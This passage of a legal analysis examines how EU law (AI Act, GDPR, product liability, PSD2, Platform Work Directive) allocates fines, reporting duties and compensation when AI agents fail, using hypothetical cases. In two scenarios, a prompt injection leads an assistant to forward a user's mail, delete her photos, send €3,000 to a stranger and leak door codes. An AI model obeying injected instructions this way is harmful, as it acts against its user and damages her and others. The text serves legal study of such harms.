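The software house also doesn't have to leave the dangerous version running while it assesses the new model. It can block all advice about gas that afternoon and send customers who ask about it to an engineer. If someone were injured during the assessment, the software house might argue that the AI Act had delayed the repair, but a judge would ask why it had not switched the function off.

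The problem is more serious for a hospital agent that warns doctors about deteriorating patients. Such an agent may need assessment by an outside body, which can take months, and switching it off could also harm patients. The provider can describe likely repairs in the original assessment, since changes planned there do not count as substantial, but it cannot do this for faults that nobody foresaw.

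The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification makes this conflict worse. It includes unplanned changes that "affect" compliance with the Act's requirements, but does not specify whether changes that improve compliance count. In the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, lawmakers explained that a security update is not a substantial modification if it reduces risk and does not change the product's purpose. The AI Act would benefit from a similar statement.

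The transitional rules give firms a reason to change older agents as little as possible. These agents can stay outside both the high-risk duties and the new product liability rules until they change enough. Thoroughly rebuilding an unsafe agent may therefore bring a firm under both sets of rules, which it may avoid by making only a small patch.

Updates also cause problems for deployers. Graux and colleagues describe a provider that changes a recruitment system and repeats its own assessment. It is unclear whether the employer must then repeat its assessments under the GDPR and the AI Act, even though it did not choose the change and may not understand it. A platform must also inform workers before a change that affects their working conditions. The Platform Work Directive sets no minimum notice, so a message in the app shortly before an urgent update may be enough. For larger changes, the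 platform may have to consult workers' representatives first.

### Is there too much law?

None of these cases meets the test in *Wind Tre*, although bias testing on platforms comes close. Kokalari and other critics of Europe's rules therefore have a weak case if they mean that firms cannot obey all the laws at once, but a stronger one if they mean that obeying them all is expensive and that firms often cannot tell whether they have done so.

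Graux and colleagues mostly make the second claim. They conclude that the main problem between the AI Act and the GDPR is the "cumulative weight and misalignment" of the rules. For example, the two laws define high risk differently. The researchers do not treat this as a strict legal inconsistency, and they warn that making the definitions the same could weaken the separate protections behind them.

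Article 4a has since removed much of the tension the study found over bias testing. But the study did not cover the Platform Work Directive, which makes such testing harder for platforms, or product liability, which pushes firms to release updates that the AI Act may require them to reassess. The argument that there is too much law is therefore weaker than the study suggests in one respect and stronger in two others.

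Lawmakers can ease some of these conflicts without cutting rules. They eased the one over bias testing by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, and they could let platforms use sensitive data for bias tests under the same safeguards. They could also exempt updates that only reduce risk from the Act's definition of a substantial modification, while still requiring the provider to test them.

The burden falls unevenly. The Viennese repair company, which has thirty engineers, is affected in all five cases, at least indirectly. The AI company is barely affected unless its model absorbs personal data or it sells its own agent. This supports Graux and colleagues' concern about small firms. The software house could do much of the work once for all its customers by supplying an agent with deletable logs, a bias test that uses fictional engineers, and a block on automatic suspensions.

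## One event, several penalties and claims

Laws that do not conflict can all apply to the same failure. A company may face two fines, have to send several reports and owe compensation to hundreds of people for one incident caused by its agent. EU law limits how often authorities can punish a company for the same conduct. Victims can rely on every law that applies, but they cannot recover more than they lost.

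### How high the fines can go

Under the AI Act and the GDPR, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The last column shows the maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. The AI Act figures come from the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke.

| Law and type of breach | Maximum fine | At €2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
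| AI Act: most other duties, including those of model developers | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| AI Act: misleading information given to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| GDPR: basic principles and people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €80 million |
| GDPR: security, breach reports and similar duties | €10 million or 2% | €40 million |

If the same or linked uses of data break several GDPR rules, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. Product liability law has no fines, and each member state sets its own penalties for discrimination.

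Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized firm is the lower of the two figures. If the Viennese repair company has a turnover of €4 million, it can be fined at most €120,000 for breaking a deployer's duties. The GDPR has no such rule for smaller firms, so the company could in theory be fined €20 million, although any fine must be proportionate.

Suppose a bank with a turnover of €2 billion lets an agent decide on loans and does not tell applicants. The GDPR already requires the bank to inform people about such automated decisions. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require it to tell them that a high-risk system makes or helps make the decision. A single omission from the application form would then break both laws, and the two maximum fines would total €140 million.

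### The rule against double punishment

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people and companies from being tried or punished twice for the same offence, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. It can cover fines that national law calls administrative, if they are severe and meant to punish. The AI Act and GDPR fines in the bank's case would very probably qualify.

The rule protects a company only against a second case about the same facts after a final decision in the first. It does not stop authorities from fining two companies for their separate parts in the same failure. If the Viennese agent leaks door codes, the data protection authority can fine both the repair company and the software house.

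In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Belgian postal company whose discount scheme had led to two fines. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million, but a court annulled that fine. The competition authority fined it about €37 million over the same scheme. The Court held that the facts matter, not their legal label, and that an acquittal also triggers the protection. But it allowed a second case if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and several further conditions apply. eucrim's *CJEU Clarified Duplication of Punitive Administrative Proceedings in Competition Law* lists them:

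- Clear rules allow companies to predict which conduct can lead to two cases.
- There are rules on coordination between the authorities.
- The authorities coordinate their cases and bring them close together in time.
- The penalties together match the seriousness of the offence.

The bank could argue that both notices have the same aim of letting applicants challenge a decision. The authorities would reply that the GDPR protects personal data while the AI Act controls risky systems. They probably have the better argument, since the AI Act clearly anticipates fines under other laws for the same conduct. Article 99(7) lists such fines among the factors an authority should consider, where appropriate, when it decides whether to fine a company and how much.

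Article 99(7) does not require the authority to deduct the earlier fine, and the GDPR has no equivalent provision. A data protection authority that acts second would still have to meet the conditions in *bpost*.

If authorities punish the same conduct without coordinating, one of the penalties can be unlawful. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million over its manipulated diesel engines in 2016, and German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. The German fine became final while Volkswagen was still challenging the Italian one. In 2023 the Court held that the Italian fine could not stand if it concerned the same facts and the authorities had not coordinated their cases. The financial supervisor and the data protection authority should therefore contact each other before either fines the bank.

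*Nordzucker* (C-151/20), decided on the same day as *bpost*, dealt with two countries applying the same law. In 2010, Austria's competition authority brought a case against the sugar producer Südzucker over a cartel. In 2014, while that case was pending, Germany fined Südzucker €195.5 million. The German decision mentioned a telephone call on which the Austrian case also relied. The Court of Justice of the EU explains in its press release on the two rulings that the rule does not necessarily prevent a second case. Austria could continue its case if the German decision had not already covered the cartel's effects in Austria. By analogy, several countries could each fine the seller of an unlawful agent for its effects on their own territory, but a first fine that covered all of Europe should prevent the others.

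### Authorities that have to work together

For the bank's loan agent, the financial supervisor would normally enforce the AI Act, and the data protection authority would enforce the GDPR. An equality body might also get involved if the agent refused loans to too many women. The repair company in Vienna would deal with a market surveillance authority instead of a financial supervisor, and perhaps also with the labour authorities.

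Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's larger enforcement role among the main changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI. With some exceptions, the office is now solely responsible for supervising an agent's provider if the same company or group also developed the agent's model. A national authority that suspects such a provider can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. National authorities still supervise separate deployers. One faulty agent could therefore lead to an AI Office case against its provider and 27 national cases against its deployers.

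If an authority investigating a high-risk agent cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for it. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

Authorities sometimes have to interpret laws that other authorities enforce. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from other services and websites without their consent. It relied partly on the GDPR, which it does not enforce. The Court accepted this in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) in 2023 but required the authority to cooperate with data protection regulators. According to SCL, an association of technology lawyers, the competition authority must check whether a regulator or court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it must follow that ruling on the GDPR but can draw its own conclusions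 under competition law. If it is unsure, or if the regulator is already investigating, it must consult the regulator and wait a reasonable time for an answer.

The ruling is based on a general duty of cooperation between public authorities, so it should also apply to a financial supervisor that needs to interpret the GDPR in an AI Act case. The ruling prevents contradictory interpretations, but two investigations are still possible.

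### Reporting the same incident more than once

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller | 72 hours after learning of a data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Normally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer | Without undue delay |
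| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Larger firms in listed sectors | Warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |

If a prompt injection makes the Viennese agent leak door codes, the software house must tell the repair company without undue delay. The repair company then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and must also warn the customers, because a stranger with a door code is a high risk to them. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, the software house may also have to report to the market surveillance authority, since the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If so, it must also investigate, and inform the authority before altering the agent in a way that could hide the cause.

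The AI Act removes some of this duplication. If a provider of a listed high-risk system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not merge these reports with those under the GDPR. In a separate data package, however, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and creating a single online entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many" and mentions the GDPR, NIS2 and the rules for banks. Neither account lists the AI Act among the laws covered, so the software house might still have to report separately.

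The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) confirms that incident reporting is part of the position national governments agreed in October. They still have to negotiate that position with the Parliament.

### Two impact assessments for one agent

The bank needs a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and, from December 2027, a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. The repair company needs only the data protection assessment. Graux and colleagues found that the two assessments differ in scope, supervision and procedure. For example, the bank must send the results of the fundamental rights assessment to the authority that enforces the AI Act, but it has to consult the data protection authority only if serious risks remain.

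The Digital Omnibus on AI lets the bank copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them there. The AI Office's template can include such references. This saves the bank some writing, but it still has to deal with two authorities and consider risks that have little to do with personal data.

### Combining claims without being paid twice

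The rule against double punishment does not protect a company from compensation claims, because compensation is not a punishment. A fine does not reduce what the company owes its victims either. But compensating them quickly may reduce the fine, because efforts to limit the harm count in the company's favour under both the AI Act and the GDPR.

Suppose the Viennese agent sends a customer's door code to a stranger and deletes the family photographs in her account. Restoring the photographs costs €900 and a new lock costs €300. A court values her worry at €400, so her total loss is €1,600. Both product liability law and the GDPR cover the cost of restoring the photographs, but only the GDPR covers the lock and the worry.

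She could claim the whole €1,600 from the repair company under the GDPR, or claim €900 from the software house under product liability law and the other €700 from the repair company. She cannot collect the €900 twice. Suing both firms costs more, but may be worthwhile if she doubts the repair company can pay or if its security was good enough to defeat the GDPR claim.

An engineer whom the agent suspends because of his ethnic origin may have claims under the GDPR, equality law and the Platform Work Directive. He can recover his lost wages only once, but he may receive separate sums for different harms, such as lost income and the insult of discrimination. National law determines whether he can bring all these claims in one case.

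### Who finally pays

Under both product liability law and the GDPR, liability is joint and several, so the victim can claim full compensation from any one of the liable firms. A firm that pays more than its share can then seek the excess from the others, which lawyers call recourse. Chambers describes the product liability rules as an attempt to ensure that at least one firm in the supply chain is always responsible.

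Suppose an attacker obtains the data of 200 Viennese customers, and the repair company pays each of them €500, or €100,000 in total. A court later finds that the software house gave the agent access to too many records, the AI company kept copies it should have deleted, and the repair company ignored a security warning. The court puts their shares of responsibility at 50, 30 and 20 per cent respectively.

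The repair company can recover €50,000 from the software house and €30,000 from the AI company. But its contract with the software house, which costs €6,000 a year, limits liability to one year's fees. If the limit is valid and covers this claim, the result changes considerably:

| Firm | Pays without the limit | Pays with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair company | €20,000 | €64,000 |
| Software house | €50,000 | €6,000 |
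| AI company | €30,000 | €30,000 |

The AI company still pays its full share because it has no contract with the repair company. But suing a large foreign developer is expensive, so the repair company may prefer to claim the whole €80,000 from the software house, which is responsible to it for the failures of its sub-processor, the AI company. The limit would then leave the repair company bearing €94,000 of the €100,000. It could have avoided this by negotiating a separate limit of at least €80,000 for data breaches, but a firm with thirty engineers may not get one.

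None of this affects the customers. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) states that contracts commonly allocate risk but "cannot override mandatory protections". The limit decides only which firm bears the loss, and here the loss falls mainly on the firm that was least responsible. If the software house goes bankrupt, the other firms, not the victims, have to absorb its share.

Recourse works differently for physical injuries. If the software house pays €100,000 to a badly burned customer, national law decides how much it can recover from the AI company for a defective model. The Product Liability Directive lets the maker of a product agree not to seek recourse against a small firm that supplied defective software for it, but does not specify whether a large developer can rely on such a clause. National law may also let the software house recover part of the money from the repair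 company, the deployer, for loading an old manual, even though the customer cannot sue the repair company under the directive.

### Suing as a group

Few of the 200 customers would go to court alone for €500. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, a consumer association can sue on behalf of all of them. The directive applies to a list of EU laws that includes the GDPR and product liability law, and Article 110 of the AI Act added the AI Act to that list. Because the AI Act gives no right to damages, an association could use the act mainly to get a court order stopping an unlawful practice.

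Austria requires at least 50 consumers for a collective compensation claim, and each must actively join the case. Dutch law can include people automatically unless they opt out, which makes much larger claims possible. An authority's final decision against a company can also serve as evidence in these cases, so a decision to fine the company may help victims' claims, although victims receive none of the fine.

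The Representative Actions Directive protects only consumers, so the Viennese engineers cannot use it. They would need a trade union, or a non-profit organisation acting under the GDPR, to sue for them.

### What insurers exclude

Companies usually buy separate insurance for different kinds of loss. General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, cyber insurance covers data breaches, and professional liability insurance covers clients' financial losses. An agent can cause all of these at once, and each insurer may argue that another policy should pay.

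Some American insurers now exclude AI more directly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, has offered general liability insurers optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and management liability that covers almost any use of AI. European insurers set their own terms, so a European company has to check each policy. Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause the same loss for thousands of customers on the same day. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures.

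These exclusions weaken Zenner's argument that insurance already covers most products and services sold in the EU, because a policy helps little if it excludes the agent. If the software house's insurer excludes AI, for example, the repair company may win its recourse claim and still not be paid. Many member states also do not allow insurers to pay fines.

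## Three failures traced through all five laws

Suppose a software house launches a general-purpose agent in January 2027, using a language model it rents from an AI company. It sells the agent in three versions: an assistant for consumers, a recruiter for employers and a dispatcher for delivery platforms. In every case below, the software house is the integrator and the AI company is the developer. Because of the launch date, the new product liability rules apply in every member state that has passed them.

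### A personal assistant obeys a stranger

A woman in Germany connects the assistant, which runs on the integrator's servers, to her mailbox, photo library and bank account. A stranger emails her a prompt injection. The assistant forwards her private mail to him, deletes her family photographs and sends him €3,000. A data recovery firm charges her €400 to restore the photographs.

The GDPR covers the forwarded mail. She is not a controller, because she uses the assistant at home, but the integrator is a controller for how it stores and secures her messages. It has to prove that its security was adequate, which will be hard if it let the assistant act unsupervised. She can claim for her distress, and so can friends whose messages the stranger received, though courts may not award them much.

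She can recover the €400 from the integrator under product liability law if she shows that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer owes her the same €400 if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. The GDPR probably covers the cost too, but she can recover it only once. If nobody could restore the photographs, she might get very little for them, since old holiday pictures have hardly any market value.

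The data protection authority can fine the integrator for poor security. The AI Act adds little, because a household assistant is not a high-risk system. Equality law and the Platform Work Directive don't apply.

### Getting the €3,000 back

Product liability law does not cover the stolen money, but a sixth body of law may make her bank liable for it, rather than the firms that made the assistant. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which is already national law, a customer has authorised a payment only if she consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it was not careless. She must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest.

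PSD2 has no special rules for agents. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to be decided by whether the user authorised the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. The answer depends largely on how the assistant made the payment.

She may have approved the payment herself in her banking app. Banks generally have to use strong customer authentication for online payments, which checks two of three things: something the customer knows, something she has and something she is, such as her face. The approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If she tapped "approve" on a screen that showed €3,000 and the stranger's name, she probably authorised the payment, even if the assistant had told her it was the gas bill. The bank then owes her nothing under PSD2.

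She may instead have given the assistant standing permission to pay. PSD2 allows consent to a series of payments, and Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) suggests that a bank's contract could provide for this. Pinsent Masons describes how one authentication could give an agent a digital credential for later payments. Permission to pay regular bills of up to €200 would not cover a €3,000 payment to a stranger, so the bank would have to refund her. It could withhold at most €50, and nothing if she could not have noticed the misuse before the payment.

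The bank would have a better argument if the customer had let the assistant decide which payments were necessary. But a permission that broad is hard to reconcile with the rule that ties each approval to an amount and a payee. Freshfields (2026) notes that payment firms still have to work out whether they can ensure that an agent's payments match the customer's instructions.

Her position is worst if she gave the assistant her password and security codes. PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep these safe, and a customer who breaches that duty intentionally or through gross negligence bears the whole loss. JPMorgan's terms leave an agent's losses with the customer, but a European bank cannot do the same because PSD2 does not let banks reduce customers' protection by contract. The bank must prove fraud, intent or gross negligence, and a record that somebody used the right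 password is not necessarily enough. Still, giving the codes to software against the bank's instructions is a fairly clear breach.

Even then, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment if it did not require strong authentication, unless she acted fraudulently. If it refuses, she can complain to the supervisory authority or use an out-of-court dispute body.

The integrator may itself need a licence. Ashurst asks whether a company whose agent helps initiate payments is a payment initiation service provider, a kind of firm that PSD2 entitles customers to use. Such a firm must not change the amount or the payee. The customer's bank would still refund her first, but an integrator that was liable would have to reimburse the bank. The agent's maker would then pay for a financial loss that product liability law excludes.

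### The new payment rules

A new Payment Services Regulation will improve her position, but not before autumn 2028. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that the Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force.

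The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that a payment a fraudster initiates or changes will count as unauthorised, and that the bank will be liable for the full amount. This seems to fit a prompt injection well, because the stranger's text started the transfer. Freshfields adds that a bank with good reason to suspect its customer of fraud will be able to delay the refund for up to 15 business days.

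The regulation's best-known new right gives a consumer a refund when a fraudster posing as her bank manipulates her. That right is less useful here. Even if the planted email claimed to come from her bank, it deceived the assistant and not her, so the bank could argue that the rule does not apply.

Technology firms could also bear some of the loss. The preamble to the European Parliament's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) provides that a technical supplier is liable for up to the amount of the transaction if it fails to support strong authentication. The integrator might be such a supplier if its assistant collects payment details.

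If she gets no refund, she can sue the integrator under their contract. She could also argue under the GDPR that poor security let a thief misuse her bank details and that the €3,000 is the resulting damage. That argument is plausible but untested. If both claims fail, she can only sue the thief, whom she may never find.

### A bank's agent rejects older applicants

An Austrian bank uses the recruiter version, which the integrator openly advertises for hiring. The agent screens 1,000 applicants and sends the rejections itself.

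| Age | Applicants | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 50 and under | 800 | 240 | 30% |

Equality law applies first, and it makes the bank liable even if it knew nothing about the bias. The figures should be enough for a court to presume age discrimination, and the bank would then have to disprove or justify it.

If none of the 120 would have got the job anyway, Austria's €500 limit means the bank would owe them at most €60,000 in total, even if they all sued and won. Few are likely to sue, because none can see the table.

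The GDPR also applies to the bank, as the controller. Rejecting applicants without any human decision probably breaks Article 22, and each applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to reconsider the rejection. While the job is still open, a second review may be worth more to an applicant than €500. She can also claim compensation for distress if she proves it.

The integrator and the developer usually owe the applicants nothing. Product liability law does not treat discrimination as damage, though an applicant who developed a recognised psychological illness could try to claim for that. The bank might recover some of its costs from the integrator under their contract.

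An equality body with powers of inquiry could obtain the figures, and the data protection authority could fine the bank or order it to stop. The bank could also find the problem itself, since it needs no special exception to compare rejection rates by age.

### The same agent after 2 December 2027

The AI Act's high-risk duties will not cover this agent unless its design changes significantly, because it went on the market before those duties begin. If the bank is still using the original version in 2028, the applicants will be in much the same position as before.

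If the integrator releases a redesigned version after that date, perhaps with a new language model, it has all the duties of a high-risk provider, including the search for bias, and the bank has those of a deployer, including human oversight. Nannini and colleagues count interviewing applicants by chat and drafting rejection emails among the usual tasks of recruitment agents, so the controls have to cover these tasks as well as the ranking of CVs.

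The equality body can then demand the integrator's documents, which may show whether anyone tested the agent on older applicants. A market surveillance authority can order the integrator to correct or withdraw the agent, and can fine both firms. That authority would probably be the ordinary one, not the bank's financial supervisor, because hiring staff is not a financial service.

Each applicant can also demand an explanation, even if an employee made the final decision based on the agent's ranking. The redesign therefore makes discrimination easier to prevent and prove, but it doesn't make a successful claim worth more, because the AI Act still gives applicants no compensation and Austria's €500 limit stays the same.

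### A courier loses her account

A delivery platform uses the dispatcher version in Vilnius and Berlin. In each city, the agent misreads a customer's complaint and suspends a courier. No human makes the decision. Each courier loses three weeks' income, about €1,200.

Lithuania has transposed the Platform Work Directive, so in Vilnius the platform has broken the rule that only a person may suspend an account. The courier can get written reasons, a quick review, her account back and compensation for the lost income. The data protection authority can fine the platform.

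Germany had published no draft law by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Three days earlier, the Bundesrat had asked the government for a bill. If Germany still has no such law when the agent suspends the courier in Berlin, she has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

She may still recover the same €1,200. Losing three weeks' income is a significant effect, and the agent made the decision alone. The platform could argue that its contract with her made automated suspension necessary, but that is unconvincing if an employee could have read the complaint in two minutes. Her rights take longer to use, though, because she has to ask for an explanation and the GDPR normally gives the platform a month to reply.

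The couriers' rights would differ more if an employee had considered the complaint and got it wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR would then no longer apply, but the courier in Vilnius would still be entitled to reasons and a review. The courier in Berlin would have to rely on her contract, German employment law and the GDPR's rules on accurate data. She might also sue the German state for missing the deadline.

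Other countries may soon differ in the same way. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, while CMS's *From gig to guarantee* found that Hungary had taken no steps to implement the directive.

In both cities, the integrator normally acts as the platform's processor and owes the suspended courier nothing unless it broke its own duties. Product liability law does not cover her lost income, and equality law helps only if a protected trait such as ethnic origin played a part. The AI Act's duties for AI systems used to manage workers do not apply yet.

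### A courier has an accident

On an icy evening, the agent gives another courier 14 minutes for each delivery, when a safe ride takes 20. It lowers his rating when he is late. He hurries, falls and breaks his wrist.

Lithuania and Germany have both passed the new product liability rules, so this part of his claim is much the same in either city. If the agent was defective, the integrator must pay for his treatment and lost earnings, and for pain and suffering where national law allows it. The integrator may argue that a schedule is only information and that the claimant chose to hurry, but this argument is weak if the agent penalized every delay.

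The integrator has a better defence if the platform set the 14-minute limit itself, because the agent may then have been safe. The platform is only a user of the agent, so it is not liable under product liability law, and the claimant would have to claim against it on other grounds.

The courier's protection depends on whether the country has transposed the directive. In Vilnius, the agent's control over his timing and ratings should help him to be presumed an employee. The directive's safety rules then protect him, and he can seek compensation if the platform never checked for dangerous pressure. In Berlin, he has to establish his status under existing German law. If he is an employee, statutory accident insurance covers his treatment and part of his lost earnings, but his employer normally owes him nothing for pain. A self-employed courier without insurance has to prove that the platform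 was careless.

If he is an employee, labour authorities can act against the platform. Nobody has to compensate him if he is self-employed, the agent was not defective, and he cannot prove carelessness.

### The results compared

| Type of harm | Law that catches it | Firm that answers | Remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail sent to a stranger | GDPR | Integrator, if it runs the assistant | Compensation for proven distress or loss; fine | Small awards; perhaps no controller if the user runs the agent at home |
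| Photographs deleted | Product liability law; probably also the GDPR | Integrator; developer if its model was defective | €400 recovery cost, paid once | Little money for pictures that nobody can restore |
| €3,000 sent to a stranger | Payment services law; perhaps the GDPR | The customer's bank; perhaps the integrator | Refund, normally by the next business day | Payments she approved; gross negligence with her codes |
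| Older applicants rejected | Equality law and the GDPR; the AI Act for agents released or redesigned after 2 December 2027 | Bank; also the integrator under the AI Act | Limited compensation, explanation and human review; fines | Applicants cannot see the rejection rates; the AI Act pays them nothing |
| Courier suspended, directive transposed | Platform Work Directive and GDPR | Platform | Written reasons, review, restored account and lost income; fine | Little, if the platform meets the deadlines |
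| Courier suspended, directive not transposed | GDPR and national law | Platform | Explanation, human review and lost income; fine | Slower, and much weaker if a person took the decision |
| Courier injured | Product liability law; the Platform Work Directive for employees, once transposed | Integrator; platform if it broke its own duties | Treatment costs, lost earnings and, under some national laws, money for pain | A self-employed courier who can prove neither a defect nor carelessness |
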